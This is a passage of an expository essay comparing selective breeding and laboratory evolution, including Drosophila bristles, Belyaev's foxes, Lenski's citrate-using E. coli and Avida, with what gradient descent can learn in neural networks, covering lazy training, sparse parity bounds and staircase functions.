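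For the number of bristles on a fruit fly, σ²ₘ, the variance that mutation adds each generation, is about a thousandth of the environmental variance. Hill applied this to an experiment that began with nearly identical flies and selected half of them each generation. The expected gain in the first generation was 0.0014 bristles, far too small to measure, and after 20 generations the experimenters had gained 0.27 of a bristle. Hill concluded that mutations seldom matter much in the first 20 generations or so. Many earlier experiments that had found little effect from mutation, including some that used X-rays to increase it, had stopped at about that point.

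Yoo (1980), in *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila*, selected for more abdominal bristles in six lines of flies, breeding 50 pairs from the top 20% each generation. The lines kept responding for at least 75 generations, and the average total gain was more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations. Between generations 50 and 80 they gained about 0.3 bristles per generation, close to the 0.4 that Hill's formula gives for mutation alone. This suggests that the later gains came from new mutations, but the flies came from an outbred stock, so some of those gains may have come from variation present at the start.

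Starting with flies that have almost no genetic variation removes most of that doubt. Mackay, Fry and colleagues (1994), in *Polygenic mutation in Drosophila melanogaster*, took a highly inbred strain and selected some lines for more bristles and others for fewer. After 125 generations, the high and low lines differed by an average of 12.0 bristles on the abdomen and 8.2 on the side of the thorax. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Nuzhdin, Fry and Mackay (1995), in *Polygenic Mutation in Drosophila Melanogaster*, found that the selected lines had more extreme bristle numbers than unselected lines of the same size kept for a similar time. Lopez and Lopez-Fanjul (1993), in *Spontaneous mutation for a quantitative trait in Drosophila melanogaster*, began with a completely homozygous population, in which both copies of every gene are the same. After 47 generations,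 25 of their 40 lines had responded significantly to selection.

Selection can use differences that were absent at the start, but it has to wait for them to arise, and many are harmful. Mackay and colleagues saw bursts of progress separated by long periods without any, as expected if a few mutations had large effects. The lines also lost ground at times and moved back quickly when the direction of selection was reversed, which suggests that the new mutations were harmful on average. Huang, Lyman and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of quantitative genetic variation*, found that new mutations in fruit flies have much larger effects than the variants already common in wild populations. They infer that natural selection removes most mutations with large effects. Natural selection has therefore already filtered standing variation, but not new mutations.

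These mutations only gave the flies more or fewer bristles, not a new organ or ability. The clearest evidence for wholly new functions comes from microbes.

Finding a useful mutation may be harder than producing one. Farmers raise more than 40 billion chickens a year, enough by Hill's calculation for more than 50 new mutations at every position in the chicken genome. But most of these birds are far removed from the small breeding flocks, and nobody can tell that a particular chicken is slightly heavier because of a new mutation. Breeders have made large gains without identifying such mutations. In a trial under identical conditions, chickens from a 2001 commercial breed weighed 3.95 kg at eight weeks, compared with 0.81 kg for chickens from a 1957 breed.

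### Selection without a response

The most thorough search for a trait that selection cannot change concerns left-right asymmetry in fruit flies. Individual flies are often slightly asymmetric, with a larger left eye, for example, or more bristles on the right. Experimenters bred from flies in which one particular side was larger, trying to produce a population in which that side was consistently larger.

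Carter, Osborne and Houle (2009), in *Heritability of Directional Asymmetry in Drosophila melanogaster*, review the attempts to breed flies with a consistent left-right bias. In 1987, Coyne used flies with a mutation that makes the eyes small and often unequal, and bred one line from parents with larger left eyes and another from parents with larger right eyes. Coyne examined 200 to 500 flies in each line per generation and bred from roughly 10–20% of them, but after 30 generations neither line had a consistent bias. Tuinstra and colleagues published a similar result for bristles in 1990. They selected whole families as well as individuals for 12 generations, and their estimates of heritability were slightly below zero, with wide margins of error. Infertility ended that experiment. It may have been a sign of inbreeding, which would have reduced the variation available.

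Carter and colleagues ran a stronger test on the position of a small vein in the wing. They selected flies from Florida and Illinois for 15 generations and found no significant response in any line. They estimated with 95% confidence that the heritability was below 1.4%. Other wing-vein traits had responded strongly to selection with the same population sizes and proportion of parents, so the method could produce change. The one positive result in the literature, from 50 generations of selection on bristles, implied a heritability of 3.6%, but Carter and colleagues doubt it because the unselected flies looked much like one of the selected lines.

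These flies are a case of zero or nearly zero heritability in a trait that visibly varies. Consistent asymmetry is still possible in animals, since flounders and narwhals have it to an extreme degree. Carter and colleagues also found that the vein they studied already sits very slightly further to the right on average, so flies must have some way of telling left from right. They think that very few mutations can alter the difference between the two sides, so a laboratory population is unlikely to contain one or to acquire one in a few dozen generations. If so, a larger population or more generations could supply the missing variation, whereas no amount of training could fix a network with too few inputs.

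Outside the laboratory, adaptation also depends on existing variation. Blows and Hoffmann describe populations of a grass growing under electricity pylons, where zinc from the metal coating contaminates the soil. Zinc tolerance had evolved under only some of the pylons. Researchers also found tolerant plants in uncontaminated soil near those pylons, too far away for the tolerance to have spread from there, but found none near the others. All the populations faced similar selection, and the ones that adapted seem to be those that already had tolerant plants.

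### Why a response stops

Long selection experiments often reach a plateau, where the trait stops changing even though the breeder keeps selecting. Genetic variation often remains at this point, and breeders can test for it by letting the animals mate at random or by selecting in the opposite direction. If no variation is left, neither will change the line until new mutations arise. If natural selection has been opposing the breeder, the trait's average will move back toward its earlier value as soon as the breeder stops selecting, and reverse selection will work quickly.

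Yoo (1980) tried both stopping and reversing selection in the bristle lines. Average bristle number fell when selection stopped, and reverse selection from generation 57 was very effective, although it did not return the flies to their starting point. Some genes evidently still varied, but the versions that reduced bristle number had probably become rare. Mice selected for 50 generations also kept a great deal of genetic variance after they stopped responding to selection. According to Blows and Hoffmann, the more extreme animals had lower fitness, and natural selection against them grew until it cancelled out the breeder's selection.

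A single gene can produce this kind of deadlock. Suppose a fly with one copy of a variant has many more bristles, but a fly with two copies dies. The breeder keeps choosing flies with one copy, and when two of them mate, a quarter of their offspring die and half carry one copy again. The variant stays in the population and keeps producing heritable differences in bristle number, but no amount of selection can give every fly two copies. Hill mentions such a case in *Drosophila* and points out that it also weakens selection on all the other genes, because the breeder is mostly choosing between carriers and non-carriers.

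A trait may also reach a physical limit. A fly cannot have fewer than zero bristles, and a hen lays at most about one egg a day. In the Illinois experiment, the low-oil maize stopped responding when its oil content became too low to measure reliably, and the low-protein maize apparently reached the minimum that a seed needs to survive. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that both low lines responded rapidly when breeders reversed the selection after 48 generations. The lines therefore still had plenty of genetic variation, even where selection for low values could make little further progress.

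The cause of a plateau determines what would end it. A population without variation needs mutations or animals from elsewhere. If the problem is a harmful side effect, the breeder may be able to select against the side effect too. For example, chickens bred for fast growth developed weak legs. After breeders began selecting for leg strength as well, the birds' legs improved while they continued to get heavier.

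### Tame foxes and short-legged dogs

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began a domestication experiment in Novosibirsk, breeding silver foxes for tameness. The foxes came from fur farms, and most were afraid of people or aggressive towards them. Belyaev's team bred from roughly the tamest tenth in each generation. Within about six generations, some cubs were seeking human contact, whining for attention and wagging their tails. By Hill's estimate, that is too soon for new mutations to have contributed much, so the tameness must have come almost entirely from differences already present among the farm foxes.

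Researchers dispute the origin of those differences. Lord and colleagues argued in 2020 that the foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had been breeding since the late nineteenth century. Those farmers had favoured foxes that were easy to handle, and some of the traits later credited to Belyaev's experiment, such as white patches in the coat, had appeared there first. Trut, who had worked on the experiment almost from the start, replied with colleagues that the Canadian foxes had been far less tame than theirs. If Lord and colleagues are right, Belyaev started with a population in which earlier breeders had already made tameness more common, and the experiment is weaker evidence of how quickly wild animals can become tame. On either account, Belyaev selected from standing variation.

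The short legs of dachshunds, corgis and basset hounds instead come from an extra copy of FGF4, a gene for a protein that helps to control growth, as Parker and colleagues reported in 2009. A cell had copied the gene's RNA back into DNA and inserted it elsewhere in the genome, and this copy interferes with the growth of the leg bones. At least 19 short-legged breeds carry it, apparently all from a single event. Recombination among dogs without the copy could not have produced it, because it was a new piece of DNA rather than a new arrangement of existing gene versions.

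Whether the extra copy counts as new variation still depends on the starting point. It was new relative to the wolves that dogs descend from, but it arose before modern breeds separated. For the people who created the dachshund, it was therefore standing variation, already present in some of the dogs available to them.

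## New functions in laboratory and digital evolution

Biologists mostly work with microbes when they want to watch a function appear that no ancestor performed. Microbes breed fast enough for one laboratory to follow tens of thousands of generations. Biologists can also freeze samples along the way and later restart evolution from any of them.

### Bacteria that grow on citrate

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. By 2020 they had passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*. Their broth contains a little glucose, which the bacteria live on, and much more citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. A few wild strains can, but National Geographic's *A New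 Step In Evolution* explains that they had all acquired a ring of DNA from another species. Lenski's bacteria could not acquire the ability this way because their flasks contained no other species.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that none of the populations used the citrate for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. Then, at about generation 31,500, weak citrate users appeared in one population. Shortly after generation 33,000, better citrate users became the majority, and the population grew several times larger.

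Either citrate use took a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations had made it more likely. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples to find out which. No citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Of 270 starting clones, 13 produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations had mattered. By the 3/n rule, the absence of citrate users among the ancestral cells puts the ancestor's rate below about one in 2.8 trillion, though not necessarily at zero.

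Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 clones and found the mutation that let the bacteria use citrate when oxygen is present. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell when it ferments citrate without oxygen. A cell reads a gene only if the gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA in front of it where reading starts, is active. The *citT* promoter is inactive when oxygen is present. In the citrate users, a copying error had duplicated a segment of 2,933 bases that included *citT*, which placed one copy of the gene behind a neighbouring gene's promoter that is active in oxygen.

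To test this explanation, the experimenters put the neighbour's promoter in front of *citT* in a bacterium from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate. It then grew on citrate, but only barely. After the glucose ran out, it did not grow for more than 60 hours, and its competitive advantage was 1%. They also examined 13 bacteria that had descended from a citrate user but could no longer use citrate, and all 13 had lost the duplication. Later citrate users carried more copies of the duplicated segment, up to nine in a row in one clone, and therefore more copies of the new arrangement. When the experimenters added many copies of the arrangement to the generation-32,000 bacterium, it grew about as well as a natural citrate user from generation 33,000.

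Many copies of the new arrangement also let the original ancestor grow on citrate, but poorly, so the earlier mutations evidently made the arrangement work better. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add a second reason for the long wait. They recreated the first citrate mutation in strains from throughout the population's history and found that it gave a slight benefit even in the ancestor. But other mutations were more beneficial at that stage, so bacteria carrying them would have outcompeted a rare citrate user.

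Researchers disagree about whether the evolved citrate use is a new function. Blount called it one in a press statement reprinted in ProSocial World's *Evolution Is as Complicated as 1-2-3* (2012). Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich selected directly for citrate use and argued in 2016 that no new gene function had evolved. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) continues the dispute and questions whether the long delay shows that the outcome depended on the population's history.

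The disagreement over novelty is mostly about the level of description. The bacterium can do something that its ancestors could not, with a protein that they already had. In terms of the digit puzzle, the ancestor had F (a citrate transporter) and G (a promoter that is active in oxygen) but not the combination. Blount and colleagues call the change an exaptation, meaning that an existing part took on a new use, and they think most evolutionary novelties arise this way. Unlike the herd with 20 useful genes, the bacteria could not have reached the combination by reshuffling what was there, because no cell had the two pieces of DNA side by side until a mutation put them there. Some later citrate users also have mutations in *citT* itself, so the transporter may since have changed to suit its new use.

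### Promoters from random DNA

The citrate users took over a promoter that already worked. Yona, Alm and Gore (2018), in *Random sequences rapidly evolve into de novo promoters*, tested how easily one can evolve from scratch. They put about 100 bases of random DNA in place of the promoter that *E. coli* uses to switch on its genes for digesting lactose, then let the bacteria evolve with lactose available. About 10% of the random sequences worked as promoters without any mutation, and about 60% could match the natural promoter after a single mutation.

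That experiment used only about 40 sequences, but later work supports it. *Predicting bacterial promoter function and evolution from random sequences* fitted a model to large libraries of mutants and predicted that about 20% of random sequences 115 bases long are measurably active. About 82% of the inactive ones have at least one single-base change that would activate them. Each sequence has 345 possible single-base changes (three alternatives at each of 115 positions), and slightly more than 1.5% of these, or about five per sequence on average, would activate it.

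No ancestor had used these sequences for any purpose. But the cell already had machinery for reading promoters, and that machinery accepts so many sequences that a random one often works or nearly works. Random sequences are less likely to perform some other functions. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that random DNA readily switches on genes in fruit-fly embryos in the middle and late stages of development, but rarely in the early stages.

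Existing DNA can be a worse starting point than random DNA for evolving promoters. Fuqua and Wagner (2026), in *De novo promoters emerge more readily from random DNA*, made over half a million mutants of non-promoter sequences, some random and some from the *E. coli* genome. New promoters arose about three times as readily from the random sequences, because the genome contains fewer sites that are nearly right. Yona and colleagues had inferred that natural selection removes promoter-like sequences from inside genes, where an accidental promoter would do harm. The evidence for this is mixed, since Fuqua and Wagner found working promoters slightly more common in the genome than in random DNA, even inside genes.

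### A bond that no natural enzyme makes

Directed evolution is selective breeding for a single protein. *Spiers Memorial Lecture* describes how chemists randomly alter the protein's gene, have bacteria produce the variants, measure how well each one performs the desired task, and start the next round from the best.

In 2016, Kan and colleagues applied directed evolution to cytochrome *c* from a heat-loving bacterium, a small protein that naturally carries electrons. Three rounds produced a variant, with three amino acids changed, that efficiently joins carbon to silicon. No known natural enzyme forms that bond, according to *Machine learning-guided co-optimization of fitness and diversity facilitates combinatorial library design*.

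Unaltered cytochrome *c* could already catalyse the reaction weakly because it holds an iron atom in a ring called a heme. In some other heme proteins, the iron carries a highly reactive oxygen atom and transfers it to other molecules. *Porphyrins as cofactors in enzyme-catalyzed organic reactions* explains that, with the right reagent, heme iron can carry a reactive carbon group in a similar way. Chemists have used this to make heme proteins, including unmodified ones, catalyse many reactions not known in nature.

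The experimenters also supplied conditions that the protein had never been exposed to. *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life* calls these conditions contrived, because the reaction needs a manufactured silicon compound with a bond that converts easily into the desired one. Much of the novelty therefore came from the chemists, who chose a protein with a latent ability and provided reagents that revealed it. Selection then made the ability strong enough to be useful. *Spiers Memorial Lecture* treats the choice of a starting catalyst as decisive for enzyme applications generally, which suggests that chemists don't expect selection to make up for a bad one.

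### Rewarded steps in Avida

In software, an experimenter can record every mutation and start with programs known to lack the function being studied. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, occasionally with errors, and compete for processing time. Each program is a sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Every population began as 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself.

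A program received extra processing time if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction available was *nand*, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five *nand* operations, together with other instructions that move the data to the right places. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The experimenters then varied which functions earned a reward:

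| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested about 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. The shortest possible route from the ancestor needed 16 mutations. If those had to be 16 particular instructions in particular places, the odds of getting them all by chance would be about one in 4 × 10²². Other programs can also perform EQU, so the true odds are better, but evidently still far too low for that many trials.

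No particular one of the eight simpler functions was necessary, since each was missing from at least one of the programs that gave rise to EQU. But all of those programs could perform at least four of the eight. In the population the experimenters studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its instructions to do so, and 22 of them also served simpler functions.

The program that performed EQU was 111 mutational steps from its ancestor. Of these steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 had no effect on fitness and 18 were harmful. One harmful mutation, immediately before EQU evolved, destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the experimenters undid that mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on the harmful change. The same was true in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU.

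The reward scheme was an important part of what the designers supplied, even though they supplied no program that performed any of the functions. A sceptic could say that rewarding parts of the answer made the result too easy to reach. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate forms, and that the zero in the bottom row confirms this. That is a good defence of the theory, but it also means that the result depended on the rewards. The first rewarded function, however, had to arise without such help. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest function, so several mutations had to accumulate in the same line of descent before any of them earned a logic reward.

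### Stepping stones and novelty search

The simpler functions in Avida were stepping stones, intermediate forms from which a search can reach the final one. A measure of progress does not necessarily reward stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull. To get free, you first have to push your fingers further in, which would lower a score based on how far out they are.

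They tested this with simulated robots in a maze. One version of their algorithm selected the robots that ended closest to the exit. If a dead end lies near the exit, this version favours robots that drive into it over robots that set out on the longer, correct route. The other version, novelty search, scored only how unusual a robot's stopping point was. Novelty search reached the exit in significantly fewer trials. On harder mazes it nearly always succeeded, while the first version nearly always failed. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those selected for distance.

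The idea came from an accident that Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Stanley was using a website where people breed pictures by choosing which ones reproduce. He was working from a picture that looked like an alien's face when its eyes moved down and began to resemble the wheels of a car. A few generations later he had a convincing car. If he had wanted a car from the start, he would have had no reason to choose the face.

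Comparing robots by where they stop works well in a maze because the number of stopping places is limited and one of them is the exit. If behaviours can differ in many ways, the search may spend most of its effort on differences that don't lead to a solution. The Avida and maze experiments both suggest that a search needs a way to preserve the intermediate steps towards a solution. Rewarding these steps preserves them if the designer knows which ones to reward. Otherwise, a preference for novelty sometimes works.

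### Solutions that surprised the experimenters

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from digital evolution researchers about unexpected results. Many involve a faulty score or simulator. Others describe legitimate solutions that surprised people for different reasons.

Researchers evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could cope with broken legs. Their program kept the fastest gait it found for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed it would find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but it found one in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. A search for speed alone would probably have discarded the early, clumsy versions of that gait, but this program compared them only with other gaits that kept all the feet off the ground.

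Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. When Thompson disabled components that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because they had been influencing it electromagnetically. Selection had used physical properties of the chip that no circuit diagram showed, so Thompson had supplied more variation than he knew.

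Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would reproduce a well-known textbook design, in which each light sensor drives the opposite wheel. Many of the robots instead spun their way to the light in loops, a solution that was new to the experimenters. Watson and Ficici found that the textbook design needs a delicate balance, whereas a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, so a random search could easily find it.

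These anecdotes cannot show how often such results occur, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. Thompson's circuit went further beyond what was supplied than the robots did. It took thousands of generations to assemble, whereas spinning was common among the robots' settings from the start.

### What gradients lack and what they add

Selection can strengthen a function only once some individual performs it at least slightly. The cytochrome met that condition at the outset, as did one random promoter in ten. The ancestors in Avida did not, and *E. coli* had no measurable ability to grow on citrate in oxygen. In both cases, a later mutation could produce the function only after earlier ones that did not improve it, or that spread for other reasons. This is possible because a population can carry such mutations for a long time and makes an enormous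 number of trials.

Ordinary gradient descent has neither a population nor random mutations, but the direction it calculates from the loss is far more effective than a random one. In a network with a million weights, a small step in a random direction makes, on average, less than a thousandth of the progress of a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it increases the loss. Even the best of a million random steps would typically make only about half a percent of the gradient step's progress.

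Gradient descent also avoids the competition between lineages that held back the citrate users. In a single step, it can make a large improvement by changing some weights and a slight one by changing others, and both remain unless they interfere.

Gradient-based optimisation needs a slope to follow. Replacing one instruction in an Avida program is a discrete change, so there is no slope to calculate. In a neural network, the gradient is zero wherever small changes to the weights don't affect the loss, so the weights stay where they are, whereas a population keeps drifting. A small enough gradient step would also never take the harmful route that led to EQU, because the loss would rise along it. Practical training is less strict, because the steps are larger and each one uses a different sample of examples, which adds some randomness. But a single network has only one line of descent. The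 *E. coli* population contained at least three lineages that coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before one of them produced the citrate users, so evolution could continue in several lineages rather than only in whichever was ahead early on.

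## What gradient descent can build inside a network

In supervised training, the developer supplies the right answer with every example, so a good variant doesn't have to arise by chance first. How far the network can move towards that answer depends on what training can change.

### Models that only reweight fixed features

A feature is any quantity that a model calculates from its input. The simplest trainable models take a fixed list of features, φ₁ to φₘ, and add them up with adjustable weights:

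f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) + b.

Training changes only the weights and the constant b. However long it runs, the result is still a weighted sum of the features on the list, so training cannot produce a function that no such sum can match.

A linear model whose only features are its two inputs cannot compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one input is true. If true is coded as +1 and false as −1, the model's output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. It must be positive for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and negative for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). But the first two outputs add up to 2b, and so do the other two, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative. Gradient descent on the squared error ends with w₁, w₂ and b all at zero. A breeder faces the same limit when a flock has no genetic variance in the direction the breeder wants.

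The designer could solve this by adding x₁x₂ to the list. Alternatively, the model can have a hidden layer, for example with the two units

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Then h₁ + h₂ − 1 equals +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. The coefficients inside the brackets are also weights, so gradient descent can change the features themselves, which researchers call feature learning.

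### Lazy training

Even when training can change every weight, the features may hardly move. Close to its initial weights w₀, a network's output is approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + the sum over all weights of (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ) × ∂f(x; w₀)/∂wᵢ.

The derivatives depend on the input and the initial weights but not on training, so they act as a fixed list of features, one for each weight. While the approximation holds, training only changes how much each feature contributes. The neural tangent kernel, which describes this regime, measures the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their derivatives weight by weight and adding the products.

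Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that infinitely wide networks with standard random weights behave this way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the cause is the scale of the output rather than the width itself. If you multiply a network's output by 1,000, its weights need to move only about a thousandth as far to produce the same change in the output, so its features barely change. They called this lazy training and proved that almost any model whose output starts near zero can be trained lazily by scaling up its output.

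They then compared lazy and normal training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A wide version of VGG-11, a standard image network, classified 89.7% of test images correctly after normal training and 61.7% after lazy training. For a wide ResNet, another standard design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

These gaps overstate the value of feature learning. The lazy networks classified only 55–61% of their own training images correctly, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned problem, in which some combinations of features take extremely long to fit. Other methods with fixed features reached 82–84% on the same photographs. Feature learning was still more accurate, but by about seven points rather than thirty. The difference between the two regimes is much clearer on parity problems.

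### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity problem, each input is a string of n random values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to find which k. With 50 inputs and three relevant ones, there are 19,600 triples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so in principle 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right one.

Gradient descent learns from averages over examples, and most of those averages are useless here. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, then x₁ agrees with it exactly half the time. So does x₁x₂, because multiplying it by the label leaves x₃, which is equally often +1 and −1. Only the product of all three inputs correlates with the label. A guess that includes two of the right inputs therefore scores no better than one that includes none, just as programs in Avida got no reward for partial progress when only the hardest function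 was rewarded.

Neural networks can learn sparse parities anyway. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on problems with up to 30 inputs, of which two to four were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The error typically stayed near chance for most of training and then fell suddenly.

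The evidence is against this being a blind search that eventually succeeds by chance. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. It would also succeed proportionally faster in wider networks, which make more guesses in parallel, but beyond a certain width they were no faster. Runs that started from the same initial weights but trained on different examples took similar amounts of time. During the long plateau, the weights on the relevant inputs were already growing steadily.

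A small case shows where that signal comes from. Suppose there are five inputs, each +1 or −1, the label is x₁x₂, and a single hidden unit outputs the sum of the inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit is active in 16 of the 32 possible cases, those with at least three inputs at +1. Gradient descent adjusts each input's weight according to the average of label × input over the active cases. For x₁ that product is x₂, which is +1 in 11 of the 16 cases, so the average is +3/8. For x₃ the product is x₁x₂x₃, whose average is −1/8. No single input correlates with the label across all 32 cases, but in the half where the unit is active, the relevant inputs x₁ and x₂ have larger averages than the other three.

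Barak and colleagues show that for this kind of unit the difference shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of relevant ones. When n is about 100 and k is 4, the difference is about one part in a thousand. An average over B examples has a random error of about 1/√B, so detecting the difference takes about a million examples. The paper's proof that a full network learns parities this way requires initial weights of +1 or −1 and very large batches, but the experiments also succeeded with other initial weights and with single-example batches.

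### Lower bounds

No method that works only from noisy averages can do much better. In the statistical query model, a learner may ask for the average of any quantity over the data and receives an answer with an error of up to τ. If it identifies a sparse parity after T such questions, then

T/τ² ≥ Ω(nᵏ),

where Ω means "at least some constant times". The learner can ask many rough questions or a few precise ones, but the total cost still grows as nᵏ. In the example with 100 inputs and four relevant ones, nᵏ is 100 million. A gradient for a single hidden unit answers 100 questions, one per weight, and an error of a thousandth makes 1/τ² a million, so this unit is already about as efficient as the bound allows.

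*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) adds network size to this trade-off. A network whose size grows as nᵏ⁻¹ can identify any k-sparse parity from one rough gradient, and a single unit can do it from one gradient that is precise enough.

A model with fixed features needs far more features, or much larger weights, than a network that learns its own. Barak and colleagues derive from earlier work that a model with D fixed features, whose weight vector has length at most R, fails on some parity unless D × R² is at least comparable to the number of possible sets of relevant inputs. With k = 4 relevant inputs among n = 100, there are about 3.9 million sets. A network that learns its features can use a number of hidden units that depends on k but not on n. This is the clearest proof that gradient descent can do more than reweight what the initial weights provide.

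The bounds also show where gradient descent fails. When half of 50 inputs are relevant, there are about 126 trillion possible sets, so the search is hopeless even though a small network could represent the answer. A program that treats the examples as simultaneous equations can easily learn a noise-free parity, so the difficulty comes from learning from averages. Specially built networks with extremely precise gradients are exceptions, but nobody trains networks like that in practice.

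Failures of this kind can occur without local minima, which are points where every small change makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives an example using networks arranged as a tree and trained on the parity of all n inputs. These networks have no misleading minima of the relevant kind, and a downhill path to the solution always exists. But from one half-learned state, every such path has order at least n/2, so at first the loss falls only as roughly the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. With 40 inputs, a step of 0.1 would reduce it by about 10⁻²⁰.

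The designer's other choices also affect what a network learns. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained two types of network on parities in which about half of the inputs were relevant. Plain layered networks kept improving on large parities as they got more data. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, were less affected by wrong labels but had trouble with large parities. In one comparison, a transformer with twice the width, 30 times the data and twice the training steps did worse than the smaller one, mainly because the more varied data slowed training. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the plain networks and used different training settings, so the architecture may not explain all of the difference.

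### Staircases

A parity becomes much easier to learn if the label also contains simpler terms. Compare these two targets, each depending on four of the n inputs:

- x₁x₂x₃x₄

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The second is a staircase. Its first term makes x₁ correlate with the label, so the network finds x₁ quickly. Once some hidden units respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ makes x₂ easy to detect, and each later term does the same for the next input. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced staircase functions and proved that a form of layer-by-layer training learns them in polynomial time by combining simple features into more complex ones. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) showed that, for two-layer networks with a fixed number of relevant inputs, a slightly more general version of this structure is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from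 a number of examples proportional to n.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to staircases with missing steps. A function's leap, L, is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. L is 1 for a full staircase, 3 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, and 4 for x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone. They conjecture that training takes about n^(L−1) steps, or about n steps if L is 1. They also prove that a learner restricted to noisy correlations with the label needs at least a constant times n^L queries when the inputs are +1 or −1.

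The effect is enormous. With 100 inputs of which six matter, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give these numbers of examples:

| Target | Fixed features (at least) | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 10¹² | 10⁴ |
| Full staircase | 10¹² | 10² |

The intermediate terms don't help a model with fixed features, because it cannot build one feature out of another. A network that learns its features needs 100 million times fewer examples to learn the full staircase than to learn the last term alone.

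The conjecture is only partly proved. Abbe and colleagues prove the number of training steps for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. In an experiment with ordinary training, a network with 100 inputs learned a four-term function in stages, and the error plateaued before each drop.

The theory also assumes that only a few inputs matter. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of a function with a separate term for every input, followed by a term for the parity of half of them. Each term after the first adds at most one new input, so the function meets the definition of a staircase. But learning the single-input terms doesn't reveal which half of the inputs to multiply for the parity, and learning that final term is as hard as learning an ordinary large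 parity.

Nobody has to label the steps of a staircase or reward them separately, because they are part of the single number the network learns to predict, but they do have to be in the data. Gradient descent can build the feature x₁x₂x₃x₄ efficiently when the data contain simpler patterns that lead to it, whether or not the designer put them there on purpose.

### An algorithm for modular addition

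Researchers chose the form of the answer in these parity experiments. In modular addition, they supplied only the answers and had to work out afterwards what method the network had developed. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by p, so with p = 23, the answer to 17 + 9 is 3. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 10 comes after 9.

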